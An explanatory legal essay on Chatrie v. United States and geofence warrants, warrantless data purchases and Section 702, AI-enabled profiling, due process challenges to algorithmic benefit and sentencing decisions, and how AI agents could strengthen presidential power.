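The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a man who took $195,000 at gunpoint from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Security footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a warrant for data from Location History, a Google service that recorded users' whereabouts about every two minutes. The search had three steps:

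1. Google looked for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It gave the police the locations of 19 users without their names.
2. The police chose nine of the 19. Google supplied these users' movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area straight after it.

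The warrant let officers make both selections without going back to the magistrate and gave them no criteria for choosing. Justice Jackson noted in a concurrence that the police had first asked for the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Google's policy therefore protected some of the bystanders' privacy. Even the shorter list included people whose phone data showed visits to homes, a school and a hospital.

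### Why two hours was enough

On June 29, 2026, the same day it decided *Slaughter* and *Cook*, the Court held 6–3 that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. Location History was more precise than the records in the earlier case but covered a much shorter time.

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
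| Source of the data | Phone companies' tower records | Google's Location History |
| Starting point | A known suspect | A known place and time |
| Period the ruling covers | Seven days or more | Two hours |
| Typical location points a day | 101 | 720 |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of a building |
| How collection began | Automatically | The user switched it on |

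The government argued that obtaining a record of someone's movements over two hours is not a search, because it reveals too little. Kagan replied that one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can reveal a great deal, and that police can pick the two hours they care about, such as those of a political rally. She also rejected the idea that looking at only a small amount of information is not a search, since an officer who opens someone's front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

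The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the service on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, without saying how often it would record their location. She added that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, involves a similar choice. In her view, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

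Gorsuch would have treated the data as Chatrie's property, because Google called it the user's information in its terms and Chatrie could edit or delete it. On this view, Chatrie still owned the data that Google held, just as a person who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car. Gorsuch also wondered whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for information shared through phones.

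Justice Alito, dissenting, compared Google to the bank in *Miller* because Chatrie had let the company use his locations to sell advertising. He also thought the Court should never have taken the case. The police had relied on a warrant in good faith, and courts can usually admit evidence obtained that way even if the warrant was defective. Google had also moved Location History onto users' own phones in July 2025, and says it can no longer search that data for the police. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

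Alito's question about where the new rule stops is harder to answer. Card payments can reveal the same visit to a clinic, but under *Miller* the police still need no warrant for bank records. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use could cover all of these, though her holding concerns only location. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, called the opinion surprising and thought people might now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

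### What the lower courts must decide

The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step. Chatrie argues that the first step was a general warrant because it searched everyone nearby without reason to suspect any of them. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor thought the second and third steps clearly failed because officers, not a magistrate, decided whose data to open. Lawfare warns that treating geofence warrants as searches may not restrain the police much if judges find most of those searches reasonable. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing because of the good-faith rule.

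The decision matters more for other companies' data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations, and also raises the question of warrants requiring Google to name everyone who searched for a particular phrase. Police could similarly ask an AI developer, for example, who asked its chatbot about a certain poison in the week before a murder.

A chatbot conversation seems at least as private as the emails and documents to which Kagan compared Location History, so police who want one suspect's conversations will probably need a warrant. It is much less certain whether any warrant can authorise a search through everyone's conversations. A company can avoid the problem by not keeping the data, as Google did with Location History. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 has a safety purpose, but it also leaves conversations that the police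 can request.

### Buying data without a warrant

Agencies can also buy data. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The speech adds that immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can buy it too. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* describes a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a database that Thomson Reuters sells.

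Phone data often reaches government agencies indirectly. A weather app may pass its users' locations to an advertising company, which sells them to a data broker, which sells them to the government. The 1986 Act forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government voluntarily, but it lets them give those records to other businesses. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this to laundering, because a broker can sell the government data that the original company could not. Many apps fall outside the Act entirely.

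*Chatrie* did not involve a purchase, and Kagan's wording can be read either way on whether the ruling covers data the government buys. In her introduction she wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data from a company. An agency can argue that it demands nothing when it pays a willing seller, and that police may buy what any advertiser can. But she concluded that officers invade a user's privacy when they "access" the data, which they do even if they bought it. Reading the ruling to cover purchases fits her reasoning better, since a record of someone's visits to a doctor is no less revealing because the government paid for it. Until a court adopts that reading, agencies have little reason to stop buying data, and a defendant may never learn that an investigation began with a purchase.

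Congress could settle the matter by statute. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not vote on it. A 2026 reform bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. Its supporters have tied that ban to the renewal of Section 702, a surveillance law, because the government's wish to renew it gives them leverage.

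### The deadlock over Section 702

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American emails a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the collection for the American's name or address without a warrant.

Those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress wrote stricter FBI approval rules into law in 2024, but an amendment to require a warrant failed that year on a tied House vote, 212 to 212. Earlier searches had covered protesters, journalists and a batch of 19,000 political donors, according to EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*.

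The law came up for renewal again in April 2026. The House passed a three-year extension without a warrant requirement, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In June the House rejected a temporary extension, 218 to 198. Democrats refused to support one until President Trump withdrew his choice for acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience (AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)).

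Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but collection has continued because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March, and that approval remains valid until March 17, 2027. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports that companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day.

In November Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that renewal of Section 702 could pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring a warrant, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) thinks the new Democratic majority is more likely to reform the law, which gives reformers a reason to wait and their opponents a reason to seek renewal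 this year.

Officials say a warrant is legally unnecessary and would slow them down, and that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. That figure is good evidence for renewing the programme but weak evidence against a warrant requirement, because the reformers would not change the collection of foreigners' messages and would require a warrant only to read Americans' messages. The Lofgren bill also has exceptions for emergencies. A better objection to the requirement is that analysts often search before they have enough evidence for probable cause, perhaps to find out whether an American is a spy's accomplice or victim.

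Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. In 2019 a federal appeals court thought that searching the collection for an American could be a separate Fourth Amendment search, even though the agencies had collected the messages lawfully. A trial judge in the same case agreed in December 2024. The surveillance court has rejected that view, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. The disagreement matters beyond Section 702 because AI lets agencies learn much more from data they already hold.

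### When a model combines the pieces

Suppose an agency buys a month of phone locations with no names attached. One phone is at the same house every night, and public property records name the owner. Roadside cameras have recorded the owner's car outside a union hall, campaign finance records list her donations, and her social media posts show who her friends are. The agency can lawfully obtain each piece, but together they reveal her politics, her habits and perhaps her medical problems.

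A detective could always have profiled one suspect this way. If each profile took a day and cost $400, profiling a city of a million people would cost $400 million, and no police department would try. If an AI model could do it for 50 cents a person, profiling the whole city would cost $500,000. The lower cost makes Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance easier to understand, since such a programme might not need a warrant at any stage.

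*Carpenter* gives critics of such a programme a good argument. The Court protected the full record of Carpenter's movements, even though most of the places he went were visible to passers-by, partly because gathering such a record had once been too expensive. Phone records removed the cost of following people, and a model similarly removes the cost of analysis. Kagan's warning in *Chatrie* about a "virtual panopticon", a system in which the government can look back at anyone's movements, also seems to apply.

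The rest of the reasoning helps them less. *Carpenter* did not change the law on security cameras or ordinary business records, which supply many of the pieces. Kagan protected Location History partly because users treat it as their own journal, and people don't generally think of a roadside camera's photograph that way. She also held that the amount of data does not decide whether there was a search. That helped Chatrie, whose data deserved protection even in small amounts. The argument about AI depends on something closer to the opposite, that unprotected pieces become protected once someone combines enough of them. A judge who accepted it would have to say how many are enough, and Kagan did not want to draw that kind of line.

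Another, older difficulty is that the Fourth Amendment has mostly governed how officials obtain information, not how extensively they analyze it afterwards. The two Section 702 rulings in favor of a warrant are the best support for treating analysis as a separate search, but they concerned private messages, and the surveillance court disagrees with them. The constitutional case is currently fairly strong where a profile depends on purchased phone locations, and weak where it uses only public records and cameras.

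Police can reply that putting clues together is what detectives do, and that nobody has a right to slow police work. Better analysis may also protect the innocent. In the Chatrie investigation, police narrowed the list from 19 users to three before learning any names. A warrant would not always be practical either, because the analysis is often meant to establish probable cause. If advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same data, barring only the FBI from buying it does little for privacy, although advertisers and foreign spies cannot arrest people.

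This reply is convincing when officers are investigating a particular crime, but it does not justify profiling people whom nobody suspects in case they become interesting later. A statute could separate the two by requiring agents to record a reason connected to an open investigation before they profile a named American, and to get a judge's approval before they profile a whole group. Alito would presumably object less to such a law than to a new constitutional rule, since he thinks legislatures should take the lead on new investigative methods.

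Enforcing that law would be difficult because most people would never learn that an agency had profiled them. Defendants can ask a court to exclude evidence, but people who are never charged don't get that chance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that agencies had collected, or were about to collect, their communications. Someone profiled in secret would have the same problem, so the law would need an independent auditor with access to the agencies' search logs.

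## Government decisions made with private software

Agencies also use software, much of it built by private companies, to make decisions about the people whose data they hold, such as how many hours of care a disabled man receives or whether to accuse an unemployed woman of fraud. Under American law, the agency is still the decision-maker and owes the person due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. This usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest such as a benefit or a job. The company usually owes that person no explanation, so the agency may have to justify a result it cannot explain.

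### How much procedure a person is due

George Eldridge received federal disability benefits from 1968 until July 1972, when officials decided that he had recovered. They had sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him why they planned to stop paying and invited him to reply. He argued that the Constitution also entitled him to a hearing before the money stopped. In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Mathews v. Eldridge* and set out the test that judges still use. They weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake (and how much another safeguard would help), and how much that safeguard would burden the public.

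Eldridge lost partly because he could still get a full hearing later, with back benefits if he won. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court also relied on the fact that officials gave recipients a summary of the evidence and let a representative inspect the whole file before cutting off benefits.

Idaho offered much less when it cut the care budgets of disabled adults in 2011. About 3,600 people received care at home instead of in an institution through a programme of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor scored each person's needs, and the state's software turned the scores into a budget. For a woman known as K.C., the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the federal district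 court in Idaho applied the *Mathews* test to this system.

The private interest was large because the budgets paid for help with eating, dressing and using the toilet. Courthouse News quoted the complaint as alleging cuts of up to 42 per cent. A cut of that size would take $12,600 a year from a $30,000 budget.

The risk of error was high too. State officials estimated that the software set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. They had built it with only 733 of an original 3,512 records, because the rest had errors or gaps, and they never checked afterwards how many budgets were too low. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. Such figures may not reflect the overall error rate, because people with bad decisions are more likely to complain. In Eldridge's programme, 58.6 per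 cent of certain appealed decisions were reversed, but only 3.3 per cent of all decisions were.

The public burden can change the balance. Suppose 500 people in Idaho contest their budgets and each review, with a paid helper, costs $1,000, so the state spends $500,000. If 62 per cent of them win back an average of $5,000, the reviews restore $1.55 million of care. If only 15 people win the same average amount, the reviews restore $75,000, and the case for reviewing every complaint is much weaker. Winmill did not make this calculation, and *Mathews* does not require one, but he reasoned that clear written standards would recover part of their cost by shortening hearings.

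Winmill held that the software was unreliable enough to violate due process. People who appealed had to show that their "health and safety" required more money, a standard nobody had defined, and the state did not tell them why they had lost. Many had no guardian or relative to help. He ordered the state to define the standard, give reasons, test the software regularly and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut.

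### When the supplier keeps its method secret

Wisconsin's highest court was more tolerant of a system that nobody outside the company that made it could check. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to predict reoffending. The program rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited those ratings in refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

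Northpointe treated the weight of each factor in its COMPAS risk score as a trade secret. Loomis could check 21 answers about his criminal history but not how the program turned them into a score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence because the trial judge had other reasons for it and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest they overrate the risk from minority offenders.

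A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it. The justices struggled to learn how COMPAS worked, yet refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the refusal was a mistake, writing that the court "needed all the help it could get".

A score calculated by secret software had more influence in Houston, where the school district rated teachers by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the ratings. The district aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a listed reason for not renewing a contract. SAS would not show its code to teachers or to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with more access than any teacher had. Correcting one teacher's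 data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change other teachers' scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared these teachers to air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He would not make SAS reveal its trade secrets, but said that if a secret method was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to strike down the district's policy. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the ratings were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district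 settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The two rulings are consistent if the test is how much the score counted in the decision. But that test gives an agency a reason to have an official sign every decision, even if the official adds no judgement. Courts would do better to ask how often officials depart from the software's output.

Idaho's assessors used a scoring booklet whose publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, opposed releasing copies. People could look at parts of the booklet but not use it at their hearings. The publisher argued that copies would reduce its sales and let people rehearse their answers. Winmill held that the risk of error outweighed this harm, much of which the state could avoid by releasing only the scoring pages under a confidentiality order.

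Idaho later planned to switch to an assessment owned by a professional association. The association refused to let participants see the manual, although it offered it for sale on its website. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho declined to let the state withhold the manual. By then the association had ended its contract with the state's assessment company. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, 20 states and the District of Columbia used the assessment, so the association had plenty of other customers. Due process could stop Idaho from relying on a secret manual, but it could not make the association keep supplying the assessment. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, the state still had no fair replacement.

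Disclosure would help less with a frontier model, because its weights do not show a claimant why it produced a particular answer. The claimant would get more from the agency's instructions to the model, the documents it was given, and a chance to run the same file again with one fact changed. Such a rerun is the nearest equivalent to retesting the urine sample. It is possible only if the developer keeps the old version of the model available until the appeal is over, so the agency would have to require this in its contract.

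### Arkansas and Michigan

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care, which nurses had previously set. Seven people sued a year later, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. They alleged that the change had cut care hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The programme served about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported.

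The state could not go back to letting nurses decide the hours, because a federal Medicaid official told it that it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate them, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department tried an emergency rule, and Griffen held it in contempt. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because his order had not expressly forbidden such a rule (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, Justia). A legislative panel later let the algorithm return through the ordinary rulemaking process. After disabled people testified, the panel's chairman conceded that this was "not the system we want", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The litigation concerned the department's procedure, so the judges did not have to decide whether the algorithm's designers had done anything wrong, but it forced officials to defend the method in public.

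Michigan used software to accuse people of benefit fraud without any official reviewing their cases. From October 2013 to August 2015, the software compared records from workers and employers, treated many discrepancies as dishonesty, and sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had often stopped checking. Those who did not answer could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount.

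The state reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and found that 93 per cent were wrong. A fuller review of about 40,000 found an error rate of 85 per cent. The rate was 44 per cent in cases where staff had taken some part, so human involvement helped a good deal but did not guarantee accuracy. An early ruling in *Cahoo* let some of the accused sue the suppliers, but the main compensation came from the state. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for due process violations, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

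### Failures in other countries

Governments elsewhere have made similar mistakes, sometimes without a private supplier.

| | SyRI, Netherlands | Robodebt, Australia | Horizon, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Government | Government | Fujitsu |
| Purpose | Pick out people for fraud checks | Reclaim alleged overpayments of benefits | Keep the accounts of post office branches |
| Scale | A few cities, mostly poorer districts | A$1.76 billion claimed from about 433,000 people | More than 900 convictions |
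| Remedy | Court ruling in 2020 ended the system | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation | Parliament quashed convictions in 2024, and compensation has passed £1 billion |

SyRI combined government records on work, tax, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The Dutch state refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that cheats would adapt to it, so nobody outside government could check whether it singled out people for being poor or having a migrant background. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, whereas in the American cases people sued after losing something or when they were about to.

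Robodebt miscalculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claims benefits during the other half, when he earns nothing. Tax records show A$26,000 for the year. The system divided that by 26 fortnights, treated him as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and demanded money back unless he could prove otherwise. The government recovered about A$751 million this way before conceding in a 2019 court case that income averaging could not by itself establish a debt. It settled a class action the following year, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme involved no trade secret, but officials had ignored legal advice that the method was unlawful, and the people affected had little money to sue.

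The Horizon cases show the danger of presuming that a computer is right. Fujitsu's Horizon software reported shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches for theft and false accounting. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule because it seemed burdensome, and courts then presumed that a computer worked unless the defendant produced evidence that it did not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of Horizon's bugs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly sought more data about the system before her trial. Judges refused to halt the case, and she went to prison in November 2010 while pregnant.

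In 2019 a civil judge with access to Fujitsu's error logs found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021. The presumption that a computer is working correctly makes sense for a pocket calculator but would be a poor rule for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question and produce a convincing explanation for a wrong one.

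### Who decided, according to the EU's top court

Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice deal more directly with suppliers. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a company or agency makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. In one case, a German lender turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender would be unable to give one and SCHUFA would not be required to.

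An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her an intelligible explanation of how it had used her data, and that a formula would not be enough. The credit firm could explain, for example, how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or judge, who would decide how much she could see.

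Both cases involved private firms, but the regulation also covers most public agencies. A supplier that sells finished risk scores to an agency therefore looks much like SCHUFA. A frontier AI developer that only licenses a general model is probably more like the seller of a tool.

### Whether a developer makes policy for the agency

Private delegation gives a private body the power to make government decisions, and US courts sometimes strike it down. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because some companies could bind their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them.

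The Amtrak litigation tested that distinction. A 2008 law told Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write punctuality standards jointly with a federal agency. The standards affected freight railroads, which own most of the track. An appeals court struck the law down in 2013 because it thought Amtrak was private. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, since the government controls Amtrak and pays much of its costs. The appeals court then objected that Amtrak was regulating its competitors for track. In 2018 it struck only a clause under which an arbitrator could have overruled the federal agency, and let the rest of the law stand.

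*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) made such challenges harder. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund needs, and the challengers complained that the FCC approved the company's figures almost automatically. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement six to three, because the company only advises and the FCC has the final say.

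Suppose a law gives home care to anyone who "cannot safely live alone", and an agency uses a model to assess 20,000 borderline applications. The agency's instructions settle some questions, but how much risk counts as unsafe may depend on how the developer trained the model. If an update cuts the approval rate from 60% to 50%, 2,000 fewer applicants get care, although no official has changed the rules. In practice the developer has made policy, perhaps without knowing that the programme exists. Under *Consumers' Research*, the developer has probably received no governmental power, as long as officials can reject the model's answers. A legal challenge would be stronger if the agency had bound itself to accept the model's answers, or if the model ranked bids for a contract that its own developer wanted.

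*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that this kind of arrangement is illegitimate, because allocating benefits is an act of government, whoever wrote the software, and the people subject to it must authorise it through their representatives. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that the law on delegation and giving reasons still assumes human officials, and proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. That may describe the influence of such systems well, but in court it could help an agency shift blame to the AI system. The claimants in Idaho and Houston made progress because judges held the agencies to their duties.

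The Arkansas case suggests a more practical argument than private delegation. If an agency must consult the public before it adopts an algorithm, it should arguably do so again before accepting an update that changes who qualifies. The argument would work best under state law, because the federal rulemaking statute exempts many rules about benefits. Governments already adopt private building codes by specifying an edition. An agency could similarly specify the version of a model it uses and test any replacement on old cases before switching.

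### Federal rules before a system goes live

Two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 tell federal agencies how to use and buy AI. The stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before such a system goes live, the agency must:

- test it under conditions close to real use, by querying it and studying the answers if the supplier will not share the code or model;
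- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs;
- have someone who did not develop the system review that assessment, and an official accept the risk in writing;
- train the staff who will use it and arrange for human oversight.

The agency must then monitor the system and offer people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. It had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply or stop using them, though its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. An agency that followed these rules would have caught much of what went wrong in Michigan. But the 2025 memo dropped an earlier instruction to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and people who don't know AI was involved are less likely to ask for a review.

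The purchasing memo covers contracts that agencies have put out to bid since October 2025. It tells agencies to secure the data and access they need for testing and monitoring, to avoid dependence on one supplier, and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Another memo, from December 2025, requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This gives the government some influence over how a developer trains a model, but an agency would struggle to test a model's neutrality on every question its staff might ask.

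The memos do not cover national security systems. They are internal instructions, so a person harmed by a violation generally cannot sue to enforce them. They also bind only federal agencies, so Idaho, Arkansas, Michigan and the Houston school district could all have bought the same software without following the memos.

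## AI agents in the executive branch and the limits on presidential power

The White House memos on AI bind agencies only for as long as the president wants them to. The Constitution and statutes set firmer limits on presidents, but practical limits have often mattered as much. The government has never had enough staff to enforce every law. Orders travelled slowly through a workforce of nearly three million people, some of whom refused improper orders or leaked them to the press. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could remove these practical limits without any change in the law.

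President Nixon's staff kept a list of his political enemies and wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit people on it. The leaders of the IRS and the Treasury refused. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that Nixon could have dismissed them, and attributes their refusal to a sense of legal duty and a tradition of independence at the IRS. An AI agent that selects tax returns for audit has no such independence unless someone builds it in.

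Rozenshtein (2025) takes this argument furthest in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He describes five ways AI could strengthen the presidency and says all of them fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine, but in several cases the doctrine is narrower than he suggests.

### What agents do in government now

The federal inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the increase came from NASA listing research projects it had previously left out. Most of the listed uses were still plans or pilots. The inventory omits the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, whose use of AI matters most to Rozenshtein's argument.

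The Department of War has adopted AI quickly. By July 2026 GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial models, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). More than two million people used it in a single week that September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Many of the custom agents probably do modest jobs. An Army team built one that cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Officials have also used the platform to write reports to Congress, which relies on such reports to oversee them (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

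Civilian agencies are more cautious. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports on a survey, sponsored by a software vendor, in which 15 per cent of federal technology executives said they had implemented agents and 53 per cent said they were exploring or testing them. The IRS uses agents to process requests, but the supplier says the agents make no final decisions.

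Human review may not last everywhere. At an event in October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Another speaker, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep humans involved.

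### Five ways to a stronger presidency

Rozenshtein expects AI to make attacks on power grids and banks so common that emergency powers never lapse. Presidents draw these powers from the Constitution and from statutes such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and courts have usually deferred to them. A president can renew an emergency every year and veto a resolution by Congress to end it. But declaring an emergency unlocks only the powers that Congress has attached to it. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Rozenshtein cites Trump's use of the economic powers act to impose tariffs as an example of a broad emergency power, but in February 2026 the Court held six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. He also imagines the government monitoring all network traffic after a cyberattack.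 The economic powers act does not authorise this either, and under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act even a declaration of war lets the president wiretap without the surveillance court's approval for only 15 days.

AI could also let the government enforce laws completely. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies have limited staff. Rozenshtein suggests that a president with enough AI agents could pursue every violation, and might even claim that the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" requires it. *Heckler* would not shield that policy from review, because it covers decisions not to enforce, and courts can review enforcement actions. But they would usually find that enforcing a valid law is legal. The claim that presidents *must* enforce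 every law is weaker, because when the Court refused in 2023 to let states demand more immigration arrests, it cited the executive's responsibility for public safety and foreign policy as well as its shortage of staff.

Mass persuasion relies on the government speech doctrine, under which the First Amendment does not restrict what the government itself says. For example, a city can choose which monuments to put in its park. Rozenshtein imagines a White House that responds to a scandal with millions of messages tailored to their readers, some containing fake crime statistics, while officials persuade platforms to bury news of congressional hearings. No case limits how often the government may speak, so the doctrine probably covers the messages, but it does not let officials coerce a platform into hiding other people's speech. Since the 1950s Congress has also barred agencies from spending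 money on propaganda it has not authorised. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by sending social media messages that hid their source. The GAO could not punish anyone, and a president who signed every message would not break the rule.

In national security, secrecy would hide systems that even their operators cannot fully explain, a problem that Ashley Deeks, another law professor, calls a "double black box". The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges seldom second-guess military decisions. In Rozenshtein's example, a military system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables a foreign army's networks within three minutes, before any officer knows. The privilege can end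 a lawsuit over such an operation even if the operation was unlawful. Congress can demand information that a court would not see, but its main rule for sensitive military cyber operations only requires the Department of War to notify committees within 48 hours after an operation. Congress would gain more by deciding in advance which operations software may start.

The last mechanism concerns control over officials. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts, that checks every agency's memos against the president's likely wishes and could supply a presidential opinion on matters as minor as organic food labels. He reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency sorted federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation using Llama 2, an open-weight model whose use Meta could not have stopped.

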